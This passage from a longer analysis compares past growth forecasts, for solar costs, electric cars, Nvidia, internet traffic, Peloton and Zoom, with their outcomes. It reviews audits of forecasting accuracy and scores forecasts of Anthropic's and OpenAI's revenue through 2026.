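Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested both laws against expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of likely costs. They forecast the costs of six energy technologies from various past years, using only the data available then, and compared the forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The laws' central forecasts were closer than the experts', and their ranges contained the 2019 cost more often. The experts also generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 than the laws did, even though their earlier ranges had missed more often.

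Even so, every method underestimated progress in almost all of the technologies. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, cautioned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the test covered a single period and technologies whose costs tend to move together. If solar panels, batteries and wind turbines all had an unusually good decade, the six technologies provide far fewer than six independent tests.

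Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, used cost-trend methods that researchers had checked in hindcasts on more than 50 technologies, which is stronger support than the six-technology comparison because the sample is larger. They write that most energy-system models had underestimated how fast renewable power would spread and overestimated its cost. Under Wright's law, these errors reinforce each other, because forecasting too little output makes the cost forecast too high, and a modeller who then uses that cost to predict sales will again forecast too little output.

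Cost models can be sensitive to assumptions about whose output counts towards learning, such as one country's or the world's. *The structure of technological learning* found that different reasonable assumptions gave very different costs for electrolysers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen, even with the same learning rate.

Experts can still contribute if forecasters ask them the right question. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much builders had to customise it, then used the record of similar technologies to convert the answers into learning rates. The resulting cost ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs for solar panels, onshore wind and solar thermal plants. Forecasters of an AI company's growth could similarly ask software managers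 which tasks they already give to AI agents, then estimate revenue themselves.

### Electric cars

For years, forecasters kept raising their outlooks for electric cars. In 2016 the research firm BloombergNEF expected them to make up 35% of the world's new car sales in 2040, and a year later it expected 54%. Its 2018 outlook forecast sales of 11 million in 2025, including plug-in hybrids, but actual sales exceeded 20 million. The IEA raised its forecast for the electric share of new car sales in 2030 from less than 25% in its 2022 outlook to 35% in 2023.

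Electric car sales have also disappointed. In 2019 they grew only 6% worldwide, after growing at least 30% in each of the previous few years, partly because China cut its subsidies. In Germany, registrations of battery cars fell 27% in 2024, after the government ended its purchase subsidy. In 2025 BloombergNEF cut its forecast for the electric share of American car sales in 2030 from 48% to 27%.

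Jung, Schröder and Timme (2023), in *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars*, tried to improve on the published outlooks by fitting exponential, logistic and Bass curves to the number of battery cars on the road from 2011 to the start of 2022. For the last two they set the ceiling at the total number of cars, so they didn't have to estimate it from early data. The exponential and logistic curves gave the same growth constant for the world, 0.56 a year, or a doubling time of about 15 months. On the three curves, half of all cars would be electric in 2029, 2030 and 2032.

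Their published settings make it possible to extend each curve to the start of 2025 and compare it with the IEA's count.

| Curve | Battery cars worldwide, start of 2025 | Log error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | about 85 million | −0.8 |
| Logistic | about 78 million | −0.7 |
| Bass | about 49 million | −0.2 |
| Actual | about 39 million | |

All three curves were too high after only three years. The logistic curve barely improved on the exponential one because both were still below 8% of the ceiling. The Bass curve came closest, and it had also fitted the past data best, with an R² of 0.99 compared with about 0.8 for the others.

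The larger problem is that people replace cars slowly. The world has about 1.2 billion cars, and people buy around 80 million new ones a year. For battery cars to make up half the fleet by late 2029, as the logistic curve predicts, drivers would have to buy about 116 million of them a year from 2025, far more than the total number of new cars sold. Even reaching half by 2032, as the Bass curve predicts, would require nearly every new car to be electric from 2025. All three curves predicted that half of Norway's cars would be electric by 2024 or 2025, but in September 2024 the share was just over a quarter, even though most new cars there had been electric for years.

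Jung and colleagues contrasted their lowest estimate, that battery cars would make up 31% of the world's cars in 2030, with the IEA's 15%. Reaching 31% would take sales of about 65 million battery cars a year from 2025, and reaching 15% would take about 28 million. People bought about 11 million in 2024. The IEA's estimate may still prove too high, but it is much closer than the curve's 31%, even though the agency had been very wrong about solar power.

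### Nvidia

In early 2023, analysts expected Nvidia's revenue to be about $30 billion in the year to January 2024 and less than $40 billion the year after. Actual revenue was $60.9 billion and $130.5 billion, about twice the first forecast and more than three times the second.

Nvidia's revenue had been flat, at $26.9 billion and then $27.0 billion, so extending the trend would not have predicted the growth that followed. Nearly all of that growth came from chips for data centres, whose sales rose from $15 billion to $115 billion in two years, while sales of gaming chips rose by about a quarter. An analyst could have foreseen the jump only from evidence outside Nvidia's accounts, such as cloud companies' orders after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

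After the jump, trend continuation worked well for one year. Repeating the first year's 126% growth gives revenue of $137 billion for the second year, within 6% of the actual figure. Repeating the second year's 114% growth gives $280 billion for the third year, 1.3 times Nvidia's actual revenue of $215.9 billion.

Analysts caught up gradually. The next table shows their average forecast for each quarter just before Nvidia gave its own guidance, along with the guidance and the result.

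| Quarter ending | Analysts' average | Nvidia's guidance | Actual | Actual ÷ analysts' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | $7.2 billion | $11 billion | $13.5 billion | 1.9 |
| October 2023 | $12.6 billion | $16 billion | $18.1 billion | 1.4 |
| January 2024 | $17.9 billion | $20 billion | $22.1 billion | 1.2 |
| April 2024 | $22.2 billion | $24 billion | $26.0 billion | 1.2 |

Nvidia's guidance was also too low every time, by 8% to 23%, although the company knew its own orders and each quarter had already begun. Executives have good reason to give a number they are sure to beat, because investors punish a company that falls short. Analysts who start from this guidance also make cautious forecasts.

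### What the low forecasts have in common

Longer-range forecasts have more time to go wrong, so the famous mobile phone forecast looks worse than it was. Dividing each forecast's log error by the number of years it covers makes the forecasts easier to compare.

| Forecast | Years ahead | Times too low | Log error per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T on mobile phones, by 1981 | 19 | 120 | 0.25 |
| EMCI on mobile phones, 1995 | 5½ | 1.4 | 0.06 |
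| IEA main scenario on solar, 2018 | 7 | 6 | 0.26 |
| BloombergNEF on electric cars, 2018 | 7 | 1.9 | 0.09 |
| Analysts on Nvidia, early 2023 | 1 | 2 | 0.7 |

The mobile phone forecast was no worse per year than the IEA's solar scenario. The Nvidia forecast was the worst per year, even though professionals made it and Nvidia publishes its accounts every quarter.

The solar scenarios were too low mainly because they held yearly additions constant, which makes percentage growth start falling at once. Anthropic's run rate rose by $16 billion between the end of July and the end of October 2026. If it kept adding dollars at that rate, it would reach about $156 billion at the end of 2027, and monthly growth would fall from 7% to 3.4%. A forecaster may have good reasons to expect such a slowdown, but she should state them rather than treat constant additions as a neutral default.

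Mobile phone forecasters estimated the maximum size of the market from the product's first uses. They counted people who needed a car phone, but most later customers wanted a phone they could carry in a pocket. Forecasters could make the same mistake by basing the upper limit for AI revenue on programmers, although some products do stay in their first market.

The phone and solar forecasts were both too low because they left out falling prices. A revenue forecast also has to account for each customer paying less. American mobile users paid about $45 a month on average in 2000, less than a quarter of what they had paid in 1985.

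Forecasters also forecast low to protect themselves. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz, in *Is solar power getting cheaper*, that experts who predict an 80% fall in costs within ten years risk being "laughed out of the room", even though solar costs had fallen that much in that time. Kelly thought the caution of mobile phone forecasters was understandable, but wrote that their errors were too large and that underestimating demand had cost money, because operators built too little network and ordered too few handsets. A forecaster who is too low along with everyone else seldom loses her job over it. Similarly, Anthropic's warning in its prospectus that growth may slow sharply is weak evidence of a slowdown, because investors can sue a company for promising too much when it sells shares, but few would sue it for growing faster than it said.

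## Forecasts that were too high, and what systematic audits show

Mobile phones, solar power, electric cars and Nvidia's chips all outgrew their forecasts. Forecasts of internet traffic, however, were far too high, and telecoms companies lost a lot of money by acting on them. In April 1998 the American Commerce Department repeated an estimate from UUNET, one of the largest operators of the internet's long-distance network, that traffic was doubling every 100 days. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the FCC, later wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. In the autumn of 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months. He took this as proof that American fibre supply could not meet demand in the next few years.

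### Internet traffic and the fibre glut

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko showed in *Internet growth* that traffic had actually been doubling about once a year since 1997, counting any growth rate from 70% to 150% a year as doubling. The table compares the estimates he made with his colleague Kerry Coffman to the UUNET rate, starting from the middle of the 1997 range.

| December | Estimated American traffic, terabytes a month | If traffic had doubled every 100 days |
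|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 3,250 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 41,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 510,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 6.4 million |

After three years the extrapolation was about 230 times too high.

The claim had once been true. Traffic grew about 100-fold during 1995 and 1996, doubling every 110 days. Until 1995, the US National Science Foundation had paid for the main network and measured its traffic. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, pointed out in 2001 that there had been no real data since that network closed. Most of the companies that took over kept their traffic figures private, so few people could see that growth had slowed.

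The figure also changed meaning as people repeated it. Mike O'Dell and John Sidgmore, the UUNET executives who had spread it, were mostly describing the capacity of their own company's network, as Odlyzko explained in *off-topic* (2010), a message to a mailing list for network engineers. Others took it to describe traffic on the whole internet.

A check against outside limits would have exposed the error. Doubling every three months multiplies traffic by 16 in a year, and by nearly 17 million in the six years to the end of 2000. Odlyzko calculated that each of 500 million users would then have been receiving about 1.5 million bits a second around the clock. Most people had modems that could carry no more than 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

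A transatlantic link run by SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, provides a small test of whether traffic was growing slowly only because the network was full, as Crowe could have argued. The link was badly congested at the end of 1998, when SWITCH tripled its capacity. Traffic rose a little faster for a short time and then went back to its usual pace. Between May 1996 and February 2001, traffic grew 88% a year while capacity grew 165% a year, so by the end the link had about five times as much capacity for each unit of traffic as at the start. One academic network can't represent the whole internet, but on this link the shortage of capacity had not been holding back much traffic.

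An error in the growth rate greatly changes how much a company should build. Traffic that doubles every 100 days doubles 3.65 times a year. If a company built enough fibre for one year of that growth, and traffic actually doubled once a year, the fibre would last more than three and a half years. Enough fibre for two years would last more than seven. By 2001, an estimated share of well under a tenth of American long-distance fibre was in use. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre network, went bankrupt in January 2002, and UUNET's owner, WorldCom, followed in July. The traffic forecasts were only part of the cause, since WorldCom had also falsified its accounts and new equipment let each fibre carry far more data.

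Yearly doubling was still extremely fast, since telephone traffic was growing about 10% a year and mobile traffic 30% to 40%. Many people who correctly expected the internet to outgrow every other network still lost their money because they overestimated its growth rate.

### Pandemic demand

Zoom, which sells video calls, and Peloton, which sells exercise bikes and online classes, grew very fast in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic kept people at home. Zoom's financial years end in January and Peloton's in June.

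| Revenue, $ billion | Year to 2020 | Year to 2021 | Year to 2022 | Year to 2023 | Year to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom | 0.62 | 2.65 | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.53 |
| Peloton | 1.83 | 4.02 | 3.58 | 2.80 | 2.70 |

In August 2021 Peloton forecast revenue of $5.4 billion for the year to June 2022. It lowered the forecast to between $4.4 billion and $4.8 billion in November, and to between $3.7 billion and $3.8 billion in February 2022. The August forecast was 1.5 times the actual revenue of $3.58 billion, even though the year had already begun and the forecast assumed that growth would slow from 120% to 34%. In February Peloton also cancelled a planned $400 million factory in Ohio and cut 2,800 jobs.

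Zoom's own forecasts were much closer. In March 2021 the company expected revenue of about $3.8 billion for the following year and took in $4.1 billion. A year later it expected about $4.5 billion and took in $4.4 billion. Repeating the 326% growth of the year to January 2021 would have given $11.3 billion for the next year, 2.8 times the actual figure. Investors seem to have expected something similar, valuing Zoom at more than $150 billion in October 2020. Its shares lost over 80% of their value in the next two years.

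Part of Peloton's growth was demand pulled forward, meaning purchases that customers would otherwise have made later. Suppose a company sells 100,000 bikes every year, and a lockdown leads half of the next two years' buyers to buy at once. Sales rise to 200,000, fall to 50,000 for two years, and then return to 100,000. Over the four years, the company sells the same number of bikes as it would have without the lockdown. But a forecaster who sees sales double and extends the trend expects 400,000 bikes in the second year, eight times the actual number.

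Whether customers pay once or repeatedly therefore matters a lot. Peloton's equipment sales fell from $3.1 billion to $1.1 billion in two years, while its subscription revenue rose from $0.9 billion to $1.7 billion, because people who had bought bikes kept paying for classes. Zoom, which relies on subscriptions, kept its pandemic revenue but stopped growing. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for usage, so they can't easily buy next year's supply today. But a company that spends heavily to try out AI agents might cut back once the trial ends.

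### Products that arrived late or not at all

In December 2001 the inventor Dean Kamen unveiled the Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle. He expected to make 10,000 a week by the end of 2002, and thought it would replace the car as the car had replaced the horse and buggy. The company had sold about 6,000 by September 2003 and about 30,000 in the first six years, or roughly 100 a week. The forecast was based on the number of people who travel around cities, but far fewer were willing to pay several thousand dollars to do it on a Segway.

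Fax machines eventually sold in large numbers, but about twenty years later than forecasters had expected. *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, a collection of passages from a book by the marketing professor Steven Schnaars, reports that sales jumped to nearly 300,000 in 1987, after prices had fallen dramatically and the machines had improved. A company that had built factories to meet the original forecast would probably have closed them long before then.

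The next table scores these forecasts in the same way as the earlier ones that were too low.

| Forecast | Years ahead | Times too high | Log error per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet traffic doubling every 100 days, 1998 | 3 | about 230 | −1.8 |
| Segway's weekly output, 2001 | 1 | about 100 | −4.6 |
| Zoom's growth in the year to January 2021, repeated | 1 | 2.8 | −1.0 |
| Peloton's guidance, August 2021 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.4 |

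Except for Peloton's guidance, all of these errors are larger per year than the largest earlier one, which was 0.7 for analysts' forecasts of Nvidia. A new product can fail almost completely within a year, but a successful one can exceed its forecast only as fast as the company can supply customers. Neither table is a fair sample of forecasts, however.

### Audits that start from the forecasts

Several researchers have tried to measure how often forecasts come true, which requires choosing the forecasts without regard to how they turned out.

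In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) checked predictions that Americans made about technology over those fifty years. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) assessed all 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener called very likely in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. In the mid-1980s, Conrad Berenson and Schnaars reviewed twenty years of forecasts for technology markets, according to Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?*. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) reviewed 16 reports, most of them from governments and international bodies, that looked at least ten years ahead.

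Holden Karnofsky commissioned the firm Arb Research to score predictions from the non-fiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein (*The track record of futurists seems fine*, 2022). He deliberately chose people who were famous for something other than accurate forecasts. The most recent audit is in the State of AI Report, an annual review of AI that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later.

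| Forecasts | Number scored | How far ahead | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| American predictions, 1890–1940 | not stated | mostly decades | less than half |
| *The Year 2000* | 100 | up to 33 years | about 45% |
| Technology markets, mid-1960s to mid-1980s | not stated | varied | less than a quarter |
| Official and institutional reports | 435 | 10 years or more | 35% |
| Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein | hundreds | mostly 30 years or more | about 50%, 50% and 35% |
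| State of AI Report, 2018–2025 | 69 | 1 year | 48% |

These percentages are hard to compare because the audits applied different rules. Albright asked eight judges to grade each forecast from 1 (a remarkable success) to 5 (an absurdity) and counted an average of 2 or better as accurate. Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. The State of AI Report grades its own predictions and also awards partial successes. Its score would rise to 57% if each partial success counted as half.

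Forecasts also vary in difficulty, and a forecaster can score 100% by making only easy ones, such as that the world will still have cities in ten years. Few audits account for this with a baseline, such as the score of a simple rule on the same questions. Philip Tetlock's study of political and economic forecasts did. He collected 28,000 predictions from 284 experts and waited for the outcomes. *Some historical evaluations of forecasting* reports that the average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. This result supports predicting that trends will continue, though mostly for quantities that change slowly.

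### Accuracy by method and horizon

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of a forecast, including its method, subject and country of origin. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts were best at identifying which events would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

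The researchers could check 310 forecasts in the sample, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). A larger version of the study for the American defence department checked 1,055 and again found that quantitative trends did best.

Mullins, who had worked on both studies, then looked only at long-term forecasts. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

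| Method | Forecasts checked | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Trends described in words | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

These rates reflect differences between documents as much as differences between methods. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 report, and the numerical trends came from three documents with success rates of 68%, 43% and 20%. One of those documents forecast urban and rural population, which changes slowly. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found its results difficult to learn from. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he noted that the audits he had found weren't designed to show which factors made forecasts accurate.

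The success rate in this study barely changed with the horizon. It was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11- to 20-year forecasts and 36% for longer ones. The scoring rule probably explains some of this, because it allowed an error of three years for a ten-year forecast and nine years for a thirty-year one. The study also had no short forecasts for comparison.

Audits that measure the size of errors are more useful for forecasting revenue than audits that count successes. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used several formulas to hindcast the costs of 62 technologies and recorded the log errors. Wright's law, which ties cost to total output, did best, and a constant yearly fall in cost came close. A formula that combined the two matched past data well but forecast badly because it had enough adjustable parameters to fit noise.

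Errors grew steadily with the forecast horizon. Based on data ending in 2009, the forecast cost of electricity from home solar panels was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with an expected error of a factor of about five. These are typical errors, so an 80% interval would need to be wider.

### Overconfidence and lenient grading

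Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of their 100 forecasts, but only about 45% came true. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, rejected the reading that they meant something weaker than a prediction. Kahn and Wiener's book also lists 25 less likely innovations, with odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%. If they considered the main 100 more likely than those, they must have given each a chance above 83%.

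Their record was much better in computers and communications, where about 80% of forecasts came true, than in other fields, where less than about 50% did. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but couldn't explain why from their data. New Space Economy suggests that some technologies are easier to forecast because they produce long series of measurements. But in Wise's sample, predictions about new materials did best, at 78%, and those about housing did worst, at 18%, according to *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*.

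Audits of the same person can also disagree. Dan Luu, who took forecasters from Wikipedia's list of futurists, gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil an accuracy score of 7%. Karnofsky, drawing on two earlier assessments of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999, rated his record between "mediocre" and "fine". Vague wording leaves graders a lot of room for interpretation. Muehlhauser's examples include a 1964 forecast that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which is true or false depending on what "reliable" means. Revenue forecasts largely avoid this problem if they state whether they mean run-rate or recognised revenue.

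Kurzweil forecast by extending exponential trends, and his record is a warning that the price of computing can keep falling on schedule while the products expected to result from it arrive late. Most of the State of AI Report's misses were also about timing. In 2023 it predicted that some group would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this took longer.

### The survivors

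Suppose forecasters expect each of 100 new products to reach sales of $1 billion, and their log errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The forecasts are right on average, and about two-thirds of the products end up within a factor of 2.7 of the forecast. The five most successful products will typically reach sales of about $8 billion. A historian who studies only those five will find that the forecasts were about eight times too low and conclude that forecasters are too cautious, while one who studies only the five least successful will find forecasts about eight times too high.

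People choose examples of hypergrowth after the growth has happened, and a product that grows enormously has usually beaten somebody's forecast. Most of the forecast errors for mobile phones and Nvidia would therefore be underestimates even if forecasters had no bias. Lists of famous flops have the opposite fault, so each side of the argument can find examples. Moderna appears on either kind of list depending on whether the list stops in 2021 or 2023.

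Some of the audits also miss failures. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten years of unbroken data on both cost and output, and products that failed early seldom leave such records. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late, but that comparison can't include events that never happened, because they have no date. Counting those events as very late would make the forecasts look too optimistic.

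Samples of growth forecasts give a less favorable picture of forecasting than the famous successes do. Fewer than one in four of the forecasts that Berenson and Schnaars reviewed came true, which they blamed on forecasters' enthusiasm for the technology and neglect of its market. The figure in Schnaars's later book was about 20%, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*. *Level and Persistance of Growth*, an early version of the paper by Chan and colleagues, found that analysts' forecasts of long-term earnings growth were too optimistic and added little predictive power. That result carries more weight than any single case such as Nvidia. Odlyzko likewise judged in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that technology forecasts are generally far too optimistic, though exceptions include mobile phones and computers.

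If anything, the audits suggest lowering forecasts made out of excitement about a market. They don't justify raising a forecast just because forecasters underestimated solar power or mobile phones. They do support starting from measured trends, especially over short horizons, and asking experts whether something will happen rather than when. None of them includes enough companies growing several-fold a year to estimate how large a correction Anthropic's forecast needs.

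## How forecasts of AI company revenue have done

Forecasts of AI companies' revenue are far fewer than the technology forecasts in those audits, but they concern companies that grow several-fold a year, and several from the past two years have reached their target dates.

### Combined revenue at the end of 2025

AI Digest (2025), a website about AI trends, surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 about how AI would develop during 2025. The median forecast for the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year was $16 billion. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the outcome was $30.4 billion, a log error of +0.64.

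Half of the respondents expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. The group's median forecasts for several tests of AI ability were almost exactly right, but its revenue forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.9.

Some respondents may have misread the question and forecast total sales for 2025 instead of the annual pace in December. This probably explains little, since of the 33 who gave reasons, nine clearly meant the annual pace and only two clearly meant the year's total.

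An old starting figure did more damage. AI Digest told respondents that the three companies' combined run rate was about $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's share of that dated from August 2024. By the end of the year the true total was about $6.4 billion. Log errors add up, so the miss splits into two parts:

ln(30.4 ÷ 16) = ln(6.4 ÷ 4.7) + ln(4.75 ÷ 3.4)

0.64 = 0.31 + 0.33

The first term is the error in the starting figure, and the second is the error in growth. The median answer implied 3.4-fold growth, but revenue grew 4.75-fold. If respondents mostly multiplied the figure they saw, nearly half of the miss came from four-month-old data. Tripling the correct figure, as revenue had tripled in 2024, would have given $19.2 billion, still too low by a factor of 1.6.

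Other forecasters made similar errors on the same question. Seven people on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) had an early median of $15.7 billion, with a middle half from $8.7 billion to $29.8 billion. In February 2025, nine forecasters from a Harvard student group had a median of $18.2 billion, with a middle half from $13.8 billion to $26.2 billion, according to Metaculus. The outcome fell outside both ranges. The first group's estimate later rose to $29.8 billion, but the question stayed open until the last day of 2025, so late estimates mostly reflect news the forecasters had followed. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third overall in the AI Digest survey, forecast $17 billion.

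### When Anthropic would pass OpenAI

In early 2026 Epoch AI fitted exponential curves to OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue run rates since each first reached $1 billion. OpenAI's had grown 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If both trends continued, Anthropic would pass OpenAI in August 2026, at about $43 billion. The 90% interval for the date ran from February 2026 to April 2027.

Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue in early April, according to SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue While Spending 4x Less* (2026). That was four months earlier than forecast but within the forecast interval. The forecast of Anthropic's revenue was further off. Tenfold yearly growth from $9 billion would have brought revenue to about $17 billion by 6 April, little more than three months later, but the actual figure was 1.8 times that.

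Epoch AI also tried a version of the forecast with a break in the trend. After July 2025, Anthropic's growth seemed to have slowed to sevenfold a year, and the statistical test favoured the version with the break by about seven to one. That version predicted the crossing for December 2026, eight months too late. The slowdown in the second half of 2025 was real, but growth sped up again a few months later.

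In its newsletter, Epoch AI called extending recent trends an aggressive way to forecast revenue. One reader replied that Anthropic would more likely grow three- to fivefold in 2026 and would be lucky to catch up with OpenAI by the end of the year. Fivefold growth would have brought Anthropic's run rate to $45 billion in December, a level it passed in May.

The date when Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's also depends on how the two companies book cloud sales. FutureSearch estimated that using OpenAI's method would have cut Anthropic's headline figure by 20% to 40%. Anthropic would then have been at $18 billion to $24 billion in April, no higher than OpenAI, and at $28 billion to $38 billion in May, when OpenAI's run rate was roughly $25 billion. But if OpenAI's corrected autumn figure left out partner sales, the two companies were still level in September.

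### What the companies planned

AI companies' own early forecasts were also too low, even though the companies know their orders and prices. In September 2024 OpenAI projected revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025, and it took in about $13 billion. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had raised its most optimistic forecasts in the summer of 2025 and hoped for as much as $70 billion in revenue in 2028. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was already running at $67.8 billion a year.

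Anthropic's plans for 2026 were cautious too. Epoch AI cites reports that the company expected to grow fourfold or less, which would put its run rate at no more than $36 billion by December. In the spring its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of "80-fold" growth in the first quarter, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* (2026). He must have meant an annual rate, because the run rate had grown from $9 billion to $30 billion in about three months, which is a little more than threefold, or roughly 90-fold a year.

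Even Anthropic's guidance for the next few weeks was low. By early June 2026, the company had told investors that its run rate would exceed $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026). The run rate had already passed $47 billion in May, and it reached more than $65 billion in July.

Outside analysts did no better. In mid-February SiliconANGLE (2026) projected 2026 revenue of $15 billion to $20 billion for Anthropic and nearly $40 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic had announced a run rate of $14 billion three days earlier, so it could have nearly reached the bottom of that range with hardly any further growth. Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months of the year. The OpenAI projection looks closer, since the company's revenue for the year would be about $36 billion if its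 run rate climbed steadily to $40 billion by late August and then stayed near $50 billion.

OpenAI's autumn was the first clear case of revenue falling short of a forecast. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's run rate at the end of November was about $50 billion, roughly 20% below the approximately $62 billion the company had expected. Yet at the start of the year, OpenAI was reportedly budgeting for only 2.2-fold growth, which would have taken its run rate from about $21 billion to $46 billion by the end of December. It was therefore ahead of its original budget but behind a later, higher target, presumably set after a strong summer.

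The Journal partly blames the poor reception of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model, but OpenAI released that model in mid-November, so it can't explain a flat October. Competition from Anthropic and Google is a more plausible explanation. OpenAI says its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter, but it won't say how it calculates its overall run rate.

### Longer forecasts that are still open

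In May 2025 FutureSearch forecast a median run rate of $39 billion for OpenAI in mid-2027, with an 80% interval from $11 billion to $70 billion. It built the forecast from separate estimates for consumer subscriptions, business subscriptions, agents and sales to developers. OpenAI's run rate passed $39 billion about ten months early.

The forecast for agents was the weakest part. The median scenario had no AI software engineers by mid-2027 and attributed only $3.7 billion of OpenAI's revenue to agents, mostly research assistants. Claude Code alone reached a run rate of $8 billion in May 2026. FutureSearch recognized that agents could push revenue far higher, but put that outcome at the top of its range.

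*AI 2027*, a scenario that Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, has a fictional leading company reach revenue of about $100 billion a year by mid-2027. It extrapolates OpenAI's growth from $1 billion in 2023 to around $4 billion in 2024, assuming that growth would gradually slow. FutureSearch's 90th percentile for OpenAI was $70 billion, so the scenario's figure would have seemed extreme to many people. That figure now looks too low for the leading company. Anthropic needs to grow only 2.7% a month from its October run rate of $81 billion to reach $100 billion by the end of June. OpenAI would have to double its revenue in seven months to reach the same figure.

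In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 was $110 billion. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below $60 billion and a 20% chance that it would be above $300 billion. Anthropic's October figure and OpenAI's November figure add up to about $131 billion, and xAI was earning less than $1 billion a year before SpaceX bought it. Counting OpenAI's partner sales in full could add $20 billion. December's figures aren't available yet, but the total will almost certainly fall inside her range, probably a little above the median.

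### The scores

The table gives amounts in billions of dollars. A positive log error means the forecast was too low. The last five forecasts are still open.

| Forecaster and date | Quantity | Method | Median or range (interval) | Outcome | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2024 | its 2025 revenue | company plan | 11.6 | about 13 | +0.11 |
| AI Digest survey, winter 2024–25 | combined run rate, end of 2025 | median of respondents | 16 | 30.4 | +0.64 |
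| Metaculus, December 2024 | same | 7 forecasters | 15.7 (50%: 8.7–29.8) | 30.4 | +0.66 |
| Cotra, December 2024 | same | judgement | 17 | 30.4 | +0.58 |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | same | 9 forecasters | 18.2 (50%: 13.8–26.2) | 30.4 | +0.51 |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Anthropic's run rate, August 2026 | trend | 43 | above 65 | above +0.41 |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | OpenAI's run rate, August 2026 | trend | 43 | just over 40 | −0.07 |
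| Anthropic, by early 2026 | its run rate, end of 2026 | company plan | at most 36 | 81 in October | +0.81 so far |
| SiliconANGLE, February 2026 | Anthropic's 2026 revenue | analysts' projection | 15–20 | 33.2 in nine months | +0.64 so far |
| Anthropic, by June 2026 | its run rate, end of July | company guidance | above 50 | above 65 | +0.26 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | its run rate, end of November | company target | about 62 | about 50 | −0.22 |
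| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | leading company's run rate, mid-2027 | slowing trend | about 100 | 81 in October 2026 | open |
| FutureSearch, May 2025 | OpenAI's run rate, mid-2027 | sum of products | 39 (80%: 11–70) | about 50 in November 2026 | open |
| Anthropic, summer 2025 | its 2028 revenue | most optimistic plan | 70 | 67.8 a year in third quarter of 2026 | open |
| Cotra, January 2026 | combined run rate, December 2026 | judgement | 110 (60%: 60–300) | about 131 so far | open |
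| FutureSearch, November 2026 | Anthropic's run rate, May 2027 | judgement, updated on news | 128 (80%: 92–188) | | open |

### Did FutureSearch chase the data?

FutureSearch has revised its median forecast of Anthropic's May 2027 revenue run rate six times since June, so readers can see how a forecaster responds to news.

| Date in 2026 | Median for May 2027 | Main news since the last version |
|---|---|---|
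| 18 June | $93 billion | new models, and a government order suspending them |
| 6 August | $115 billion | updated revenue estimates |
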